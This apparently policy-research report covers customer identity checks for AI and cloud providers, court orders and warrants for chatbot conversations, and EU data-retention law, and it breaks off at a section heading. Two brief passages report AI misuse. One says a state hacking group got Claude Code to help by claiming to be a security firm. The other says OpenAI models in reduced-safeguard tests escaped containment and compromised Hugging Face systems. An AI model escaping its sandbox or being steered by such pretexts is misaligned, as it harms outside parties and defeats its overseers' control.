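On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), an announcement by its Bureau of Industry and Security. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the companies would have had to set up a customer identification program, make sure their foreign resellers had one, verify foreign customers, and report certain transactions involving large AI models. They would have had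 to establish the identity of all their customers, because a company can't know who is foreign without asking.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the scope of Commerce's proposed rule was incoherent, that its standards gave too little guidance, and that it did not account for which company in the chain holds the customer's information. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule since. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

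Commerce has since turned to export controls, and in November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on the 19th. Exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than someone using a chatbot from Shanghai would need. A data center has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, but not what they use the computing power for or which employees use it.

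The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, is closer to the SAR. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, a company would have less reason than a bank to file defensively.

### Identity checks in 2026

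Apart from child-protection laws, American and European rules mostly let AI providers decide whose identity to verify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, finds that cloud companies verify customers inconsistently and that no binding rules govern access to models.

The companies have nonetheless begun to check users' identities. *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the checks as of June. OpenAI estimated users' ages from their behavior, and an adult whom it mistook for a minor could correct this with an identity document and a live selfie. Anthropic planned to ask for verification in some situations from 8 July, probably including complex agent tasks. OpenAI also required organizations that use its API to verify themselves with an identity document, and each document could verify only one organization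 every 90 days. These rules make it harder for resellers to open accounts in bulk, but they also attach a developer's name to the record of requests.

The government has chosen the customers for the most capable models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that hackers would use the models to find software flaws. Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Both companies have since released newer models to the public.

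Officials can't approve customers without learning who they are, so this arrangement gave them a list of the first organizations to use the strongest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described it as shifting power from the companies to the government. The factual basis for the arrangement was also in dispute. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

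Verified access is less developed in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends that harmless material stay open to everyone and that information on the most dangerous pathogens stay restricted even for verified researchers. It also notes that researchers can share their logins, that impostors can fake credentials, and that an identity check establishes who people are but not what they intend. Biology has a second checkpoint, because anyone trying to build a pathogen may have to order DNA from a company that can screen both the customer and the sequence. That check requires no record of what anyone asked a chatbot, though customers can evade it by splitting an order into fragments.

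### The attacks of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence for monitoring AI use is the recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Provider monitoring has exposed such a campaign before. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an automated hacking system on Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the targets. The group had told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm.

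Monitoring would also miss much of what the British agency warned about. The agency said that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with access that others had illicitly resold. Identity checks would make reselling harder but would do nothing about open models that attackers run themselves. The agency described the attacks as faster and cheaper but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. A government might therefore prevent more break-ins by improving security at hospitals and water companies than by keeping a register of AI users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that governments require developers, hosts and users of AI to secure the systems they control.

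During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customer checks could not have helped, because the incident did not involve a customer.

Investigators can also find attackers without an identity register. The newsletter writer Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, summarizes the security firm CrowdStrike's work on a series of attacks on South Korean banks. The attacker had left folders containing his AI chat histories open on the internet, and CrowdStrike used them to form a tentative view of who he was. One careless hacker is little evidence about others, but the case shows how much chat histories can reveal about a user.

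### What metering can catch

Providers could spot some of these threats from metering records, without reading any text.

| Activity | What metering and account records show | What only the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model in secret | Heavy, steady use of many connected chips | What the model is for |
| Reselling access through many accounts | Shared payment cards, use around the clock | What the buyers do with it |
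| An automated break-in | Perhaps thousands of rapid requests | Whether the target had agreed to a test |
| One question about making a virus more dangerous | Nothing unusual | The question itself |
| Attacks with an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer | Nothing | Nothing, because no provider has the text |

The first row has the best evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from customers who were not trying to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who were. The method also only separates training from other work, so it can't tell a harmful model from a useful one.

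For the use of finished models, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest combining the signals. Suppose a hospital hires a freelancer to test its defenses, and she asks a model to search the hospital's software for flaws. Her usage jumps, and a classifier flags her requests as possible hacking. Together the two signals might justify reading the relevant logs, unless the activity fits the known purpose of a verified user. If she has registered as a security tester, perhaps nobody reads her logs. The identity check would then keep her requests private, and a professional with nothing to hide from the provider might well accept it.

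Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the scale their suggestion requires would be legally and commercially viable, and they are unsure that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. They also cite a 2024 objection that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Customers who rent bare hardware or have highly confidential workloads would need sealed computing technology that is still developing.

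Customers can also split their use among providers. Ansari notes that someone turned away by one cloud company can spread the work over several others or move it abroad. The baker's three deposits were split in a similar way, but they all went to one bank, which could add them up. If an attacker sends a third of the work to each of three providers, each provider's record may look unremarkable.

American law lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Egan and Heim want similar cooperation among cloud companies and ask the government to clarify that antitrust law allows it. Such sharing would be dangerous for ordinary AI users. If one provider wrongly flagged a novelist's research into poisons, the flag could reach every other provider, and under a secrecy rule like the one for banks, none of them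 could explain it to the novelist.

### Privacy objections and the replies

The most obvious objection to identity checks is that they link a record of questions to a named person. A provider may already know a paying user's name from a payment card, but a free user with a throwaway email address has some anonymity, which an identity document removes. Hackers also have reason to steal the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had gained access to identity photos of about 70,000 users through a customer-support contractor.

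Supporters reply that a usage threshold would exempt almost everyone. This is convincing for Egan and Heim's scheme, because very few customers use thousands of chips for weeks, but less so for dangerous questions. A single request about a pathogen may matter more than a million requests for recipes, and a threshold based on volume would miss it.

A second reply is that providers need to inspect only a targeted subset of the logs. Goemans and colleagues describe software that would retain and inspect logs only when a highly accurate test indicates a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. This protects people much better than storing everything, but the software still has to process all customers' text to decide what to keep. The base-rate problem in the search for violent users applies here too.

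The most promising reply is to have an outside body check identities and tell the provider only what it needs to know. According to Huxiu, OpenAI learns from such a check only that a person is an adult. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes something similar for transactions by AI agents. Each agent would carry a credential that businesses verify, as banks verify customers, but the person behind the agent would stay unnamed unless investigators later required the name. A professional body could likewise certify that a user is a security tester and keep the user's name to itself.

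Such a body would still have to catch members who lend out their credentials, which is harder if no one can see who is using a credential. If it recorded every use, it would become the central register that the design was supposed to avoid. It should therefore confirm a credential without learning which service requested the check, and reveal a name only under a court order.

Under any design, a legislature could avoid two faults of the bank reporting system from the start. It could require agencies to record which reports helped them, so that it could repeal the reporting duty if it proved useless. It could also require notice to reported users after a delay, as with reports of violent users, so that someone in the baker's position could explain.

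### Who loses access

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but good reasons not to show them, such as an employee asking how to report a crime by their boss, or a woman who fears her husband will find out she asked about divorce. A student whose name and face don't match her passport may fail a selfie check for reasons unrelated to risk.

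Providers could also drop whole groups of customers, as banks do. Independent security researchers, foreign charities and tiny software companies cost more to verify than they bring in. When the administration barred foreigners from Fable 5, Americans lost access too. On a smaller scale, the 90-day limit on identity documents means that a developer who founded two companies in the same month could verify only one of them.

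Huxiu expects services to offer limited features to people who don't verify their identity and the strongest models to those who do. People who refuse can switch to open models on their own computers, which are weaker but unmonitored. Someone asking about a numb hand doesn't need a model with advanced hacking abilities. If a provider kept its unverified service good enough to answer medical and legal questions, it could restrict hacking tools without asking that person for a passport.

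## Court orders and police warrants for ChatGPT conversations

Courts and police can already obtain what people type into chatbots, even without an identity register or a new reporting duty. The largest handover so far came from a copyright lawsuit in which no government agency had asked for anything.

### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Other publishers and authors also sued, and one federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. The publishers claim that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles almost word for word. They wanted stored conversations to show how often this happened, and they feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete those conversations.

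On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep and separately store all conversation logs it would normally have deleted. *The Surveillance State*, a critique by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, quotes the order. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and most API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. If someone asked about a numb hand that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still kept a copy.

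OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's decisions, rejected the objection in June. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. That is a fair reading of the agreement, though few people think of it when they press "delete". A ChatGPT user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused, answering that the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency. But the police could have sought a warrant for the saved chats as long as they existed.

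OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company returned to deleting them within 30 days. It still had to keep what it had already saved.

### The 20 million logs, and 88 million more

In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and they accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations.

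Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million. Data Privacy + Security Insider, a law firm's blog, sets out her reasons. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, and conversations that contain no news articles can bear on that defense. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT rarely repeats an article, for example, somebody has to count the conversations in which it did not. Wang accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found three safeguards sufficient:

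- The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds.
- OpenAI would remove identifying details.
- A protective order restricted the use of the material to the lawsuit.

Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 ruling about secret wiretaps in an insider-trading investigation. Stein replied that people had given their words to ChatGPT voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's right to store them. He also found no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. A privacy regulator would first ask whether a smaller disclosure would be enough, but an American judge in a civil case does not have to. Still, the publishers had a good reason to refuse OpenAI's offer, since they would have had to trust their opponent's search.

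According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded temporary and deleted ones. It therefore contained none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had spent more than four months saving. This makes the preservation order harder to justify, even if the publishers had other uses for those chats.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That makes them better evidence of copying than later logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". It also reports that the two sides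 were to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference, which the people who wrote the conversations could not attend.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, went on deleting after the May 2025 order, and hid for two years that it could search its logs. It also alleges that OpenAI redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they became "unusable". The redaction complaint is plausible in one respect, because software that removes enough detail to protect people may also remove the names and dates that identify a news story.

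### What de-identification leaves in the text

De-identification works well on a table with a column for names, but in a conversation, software has to find identifying details wherever they occur. It can usually catch a name, an email address or a telephone number. But if the person with the numb hand had written, "I'm the only vet on the island and I can't hold a scalpel," anyone who knows the island would know who wrote it, even though the sentence contains no name.

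In 2006 AOL released about 20 million web searches for research, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters from The New York Times soon traced user 4417749, who had searched for "numb fingers" and for landscapers in her town, to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Language models can now do part of that work. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments and asked it to infer details such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

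The publishers' sample is safer than the AOL release because a protective order binds the people who read it. If nothing links one user's conversations to each other, readers also can't piece together months of that person's activity, as reporters did with the AOL data. But a single long chat can contain as much about a person as a year of searches. The greater danger is a leak, or a later case in which a judge treats de-identification as sufficient and orders fewer restrictions.

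### Deleted, and never stored

A court order to keep data overrides a company's promise to delete it, and OpenAI's users had no practical way to enforce that promise. Data that a company never stored is much safer. Google used to keep users' location histories on its own servers and received thousands of police demands for them. In July 2025 it moved the histories to users' phones, and it now says it can't answer such demands.

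This protection is limited because a court can order a company to begin keeping records. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to save visitor data that its computers had held only briefly in memory. Such an order applies only from then on, so it cannot expose past conversations that a provider never stored. If the provider instead deletes conversations on a schedule, the order may expose any that have not yet been deleted.

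### What the police must show

In criminal cases the main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets three levels of demand.

| Demand | What the police need | What it could obtain from an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge | Name, address, payment details, times of use |
| Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material | Other records without text, probably including detailed metering records |
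| Warrant | Probable cause, and a judge's approval of a specific search | Prompts and answers |

The Stored Communications Act allows police to get some stored messages without a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large companies have insisted on warrants for content ever since. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations. A safety flag is harder to classify, because it is a record about an account, but a flag labeled "self-harm" also reveals what the person wrote about.

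Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people and services that store or process data for customers. A chatbot conversation has only one human participant, but Pfefferkorn (2026), a surveillance-law researcher at Stanford, concludes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers it. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what passes between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, although a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of one. Pfefferkorn sees no reason to treat prompts differently and counts the model's answers as content too. This seems the better reading, although no high court has settled the question.

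The classification also matters because the Act limits what a company may disclose voluntarily. A covered provider can give police a conversation in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Apart from this and a few other exceptions, it needs the user's consent. The legality of Anthropic's broad policy on reporting harm to property might then depend on whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent. The Act also has no general exception for civil subpoenas, so a husband in a divorce would have to demand his wife's chats from her rather than from OpenAI. The New York orders fit awkwardly with that rule, even though OpenAI was a party to the case and removed the names.

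Police can also ask a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account for 90 days while they seek a warrant. If the user deletes a chat during that time, the provider may still have it.

### A suspect found through his prompts

In 2025 an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The agent did not know who the man was, but the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to find the account and supply the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. The government had already arrested a suspect by the time OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

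Forbes reported on what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the warrant properly limited. The agents already had good evidence against one unidentified person, and they asked for the account that had received two particular long answers. A chatbot is very unlikely to give two people the same several hundred words, so the chance of exposing an uninvolved person's data was small.

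Still, the method resembles a reverse search, which demands the records of everyone who did a certain thing instead of those of a named person. Police already use reverse keyword warrants to ask Google who searched for a phrase. A warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a house that later burned down may identify the arsonist, but it may also identify party guests and a pizza driver. Pfefferkorn calls the chatbot version a "reverse prompt warrant". OpenAI's policy is that a demand must unambiguously identify the accounts it concerns, but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this to a prompt that many people had typed. She also asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant that targets protesters or people seeking an abortion, and whether it would contest a court order not to tell the user.

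### How often governments ask

The companies publish counts of the demands they receive. OpenAI's latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency*, and the other figures come from the two companies' half-yearly reports.

| Period | Company | Requests for account data | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 224 | 75 | 10 |
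| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| January–June 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794, but that is still very low for a service with more than a billion users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for conversations, covering eight accounts, and answered both. It also received seven requests to preserve data.

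The table omits most of what reaches the authorities. American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The emergency column counts police requests, so it would not include a conversation that a company reported on its own initiative, like the one in Florida. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request. The table leaves out civil cases too, including one in which a court order covered 20 million conversations.

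The numbers may not stay small. Google received its first demand for data on everyone near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 such demands in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all the American warrants it received.

### The third-party doctrine after Chatrie

Whether the Constitution itself requires a warrant depends on the third-party doctrine, the rule under which James Harper lost the Coinbase case. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a telephone. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend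 collecting telephone records in bulk.

The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained at least a week of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, and the Court held that they needed a warrant. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about his life than checks or dialed numbers do, and that he had not really "shared" them, because a phone produces them whenever it is on and people can hardly live without one.

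The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After an armed robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 meters of a credit union during a one-hour period. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine for a closer look and then learned the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that collecting two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature.

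Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared Google's location history to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that people regard as their own even though a company stores them. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the data were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment. Three justices dissented.

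Conversations with a chatbot fit Kagan's reasoning well. They can reveal more than someone's movements, since a visit to a clinic only hints at what a patient may type out in full. Many people also reread their saved chats, and the woman arrested in Florida described hers as a diary. The best counterargument is that a phone records its location in the background, while a user deliberately types every prompt and sends it to a company's computer. But people also deliberately type emails and send them through Gmail, and Kagan plainly regards those as private. Her remark about email was not part of the ruling, as the ACLU of Massachusetts points out, so lower courts don't have to follow it.

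Metering records look more like the dialed numbers in *Smith*. A court would probably let police see a month's bill without a warrant. A year of entries reveals much more about a person's habits, so a defendant could argue that they are closer to *Carpenter*. The bank-style reports discussed earlier would probably survive *Chatrie* too, since Kagan distinguished *Miller* without overruling it.

### Who else typed this?

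Even if police need a warrant to search for a prompt, a judge must decide which warrants are lawful. The Court left the lawfulness of Chatrie's warrant to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held its last two stages unlawful because the police, rather than a judge, decided whom to examine more closely. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. As with the Coinbase summons, strangers' privacy depended on a company's willingness to object.

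State courts disagree about keyword searches. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2023 that people have a protected interest in their search history, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a keyword warrant in a rape investigation. According to Fallon, a lawyer who has compared the rulings, it held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers thinks *Chatrie* gives lawyers grounds to challenge such decisions, and it argues that AI prompts deserve the same protection as searches.

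The case for reverse searches is strongest when the police have a serious crime and no suspect. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators have used keyword searches after bombings in Texas, a fatal arson in Colorado and the assassination of a Brazilian politician. In the arson case, police asked Google who had looked up the address of the house in the days before the fire, and Google identified only eight accounts. A ban on reverse searches would have protected the few innocent people among them but might have left the murder of five people unsolved.

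Police might make three kinds of demands to an AI provider. The first is for the account that received a specific 400-word answer, which will almost certainly expose one person. The second is for everyone who asked about a particular house the day before it burned, which may expose ten. The third is for everyone in Texas who asked last month where to get abortion pills, which could expose thousands, and asking that question is not a crime. A judge who requires probable cause for each person should approve the first and refuse the third. The second is open to dispute, and the answer may depend on how narrow the period is and whether police learn any names before a judge has seen the anonymous results.

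Chatbots also make reverse searches less precise. People who look up an address tend to type the same few words, but people who plan an arson with a chatbot will each phrase it differently. Police would want everyone who asked something similar, so the provider would have to run a model over all users' conversations and rely on it to identify similar requests. This would create the false-alarm problem described earlier for violent threats, and police would also have a file on each person wrongly flagged.

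A legislature could allow reverse searches only when police are looking for exact text and investigating a serious crime. It could also require a judge's approval at each stage and make police notify the people they had cleared. Investigators would lose some cases under these limits. The limits would need to come from a statute because the good-faith exception often lets prosecutors use evidence from a warrant that a court later finds defective, so police have little reason to avoid broad requests.

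### Whether chats should be privileged

A warrant requirement controls how police obtain a conversation, while a legal privilege would keep it out of court even if police had a good reason to want it. After the preservation order in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an "AI privilege" and argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

The best support for Altman's idea is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists. The Court reasoned that without it patients would say less, so much of the evidence courts sought would never exist. Someone facing a custody hearing may likewise avoid asking a chatbot about a drinking problem if a court could obtain the conversation. People who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist are the most likely to rely on a chatbot instead, and they now have the least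 protection.

Courts in 2026 have not created such a privilege, though they have applied older rules to chatbots. In February Judge Jed Rakoff of the Manhattan court ruled that prosecutors could read documents that Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had prepared with Claude and then given to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose what users typed, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Heppner's lawyers had also not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

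In the same month a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. He relied on the work-product rule, which protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. They normally lose that protection only by disclosing the material to their opponent or making such disclosure likely. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing her material to another person. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare his documents, whereas she was acting as her own lawyer. But they give more protection to a poor litigant who represents herself than to a defendant who prepares notes for his lawyer on his own initiative. In June a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, according to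 Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026). The judge did not decide whether the records included privileged defense material.

A general privilege would have serious drawbacks. The lawsuits over Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting depend on ChatGPT conversations, and a company could try to use the privilege to keep its product's answers out of court. Lawyers and therapists also earn their privileges by accepting duties, such as loyalty to the client, that a licensing board can enforce. An AI provider has no such duty, and its staff may read a flagged chat and send it to the police. People might confide more in a chatbot if the law treated their chats as confidential, even while the company kept storing the chats and perhaps training on them.

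A narrower privilege would avoid some of this. It could belong to the user rather than the company, cover only requests for medical, psychological or legal help, and exclude plans for future crimes, as lawyer-client privilege does. Parents could then waive it on behalf of a child who had died. Someone would still have to separate the privileged messages from the rest, even within a single conversation, because people move from a legal question to a recipe and back. When American prosecutors seize a lawyer's files, a separate team often does the sorting so that the investigators don't see privileged papers. That could work for the 146 requests for conversations that OpenAI received in half a year, but a court sorting 20 million logs would have to rely on software.

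## Telephone and internet records kept for police and intelligence agencies

Police cannot get a record from a company that has already deleted it, even with a warrant. Telephone and internet companies delete many of their records, so governments in Europe and the United States have had records kept about everyone. European law required the companies to store the records for the police, while a US intelligence agency took its own copy. Both schemes ended after courts objected to their scale, and both produced evidence on whether such records help.

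### What the 2006 directive made companies keep

The European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. Every member state had to make telephone and internet companies keep certain records for between six months and two years. The authorities could obtain them in specific cases to investigate serious crime, which each country defined for itself.

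Suppose the person with the numb hand had phoned a neurology clinic instead of asking a chatbot. The telephone company would have kept both numbers, the caller's name and address, the start and end times of the call, the cell tower where it began and codes identifying the two phones. For internet use, companies had to keep IP addresses, log-in and log-off times and the recipients of emails. The directive banned them from keeping the content of any communication or the web pages people visited. An official would see that the person had called the clinic but not why, although four calls there in a week and one to a disability lawyer would suggest the reason.

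The duty applied only to data that companies already generated or processed while providing the service, but they could no longer delete that data when they had finished with it.

### Digital Rights Ireland

An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws that put the directive into effect. On 8 April 2014 the EU's highest court ruled on both cases and declared the directive invalid from the day it took effect. The Court accepted that the records could help to fight serious crime. It also found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, because companies could not keep content. But Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), its summary of the judgment, describes a "particularly serious interference" with privacy that went beyond what was strictly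 necessary. The Court had four main reasons:

- **Coverage.** The directive applied to practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as doctors.
- **Access.** It set no objective limit on who could use the records, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve requests.
- **Time.** It allowed the same range of six to 24 months for every kind of data, however useful that kind was.
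- **Security.** Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records, and nothing guaranteed that they would destroy them at the end.

A better directive could have fixed the last three faults. The first is harder to fix, because the purpose of general retention is to keep records on people nobody suspects yet.

### What European countries may still require

The national laws outlasted the directive. The day after the ruling, the Swedish company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records, and the regulator ordered it to continue. The Court combined that dispute with a challenge to British law by the politician Tom Watson and others. In December 2016 it ruled in *Tele2/Watson* that a country may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Traffic data show who communicated with whom, when and for how long. A country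 may require targeted retention to fight serious crime, limited on objective grounds to certain people, places or periods. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body must approve access beforehand.

Applying these principles, the Court held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that the more serious a government's purpose, the more records it may require companies to keep.

| Records | Whose | Purpose | Main conditions |
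|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | National security | A serious threat that is real and current or foreseeable, a time limit, and review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data | Selected people or places | Serious crime | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria |
| IP addresses of internet connections | Everyone's | Serious crime | A strictly necessary period |
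| Subscribers' names and contact details | Everyone's | Any crime | Lawful access rules |
| Data the company still holds, which it must "freeze" on request | People linked to a case | Serious crime | A time limit and court review |

A shorter retention period does not make general retention lawful. In 2022 the Court rejected a German law that would have required providers to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for four.

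The exception for national security is wide in practice. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a scholar's finding that France's public prosecutor has affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994. France also appears to let investigators freeze data kept on that ground and then use them in ordinary criminal cases. The Court has ruled that police may use such data only for the original purpose or a more important one, so this is the kind of function creep the scale was meant to prevent.

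The Court loosened the rule on IP addresses in the *Hadopi* case of April 2024. Hadopi was the French agency that sent warnings to people who shared copyrighted films and music. Rights holders gave it the IP addresses, and it asked internet companies for the names. The Court allowed this and ruled that a country may make companies keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime in general. The companies must keep the different kinds of data separate in a "genuinely watertight" way, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's life. The agency needed outside approval only when it wanted to link the same person to shared files for a third time.

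La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) condemns the ruling for allowing access for "petty purposes" without prior court review. The group is right that the purpose has become much less serious, going from serious crime to film sharing in ten years. But if regulators could check that companies follow the separation rule, it might protect people better than a promise to use the data only for serious crime.

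In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed that the same reasoning about separating records could also allow general retention of all traffic and location data under strict conditions. According to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would still reject several Belgian rules, because Belgium required no real separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long. His opinion does not bind the Court.

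### A successor directive, and Canada's bill

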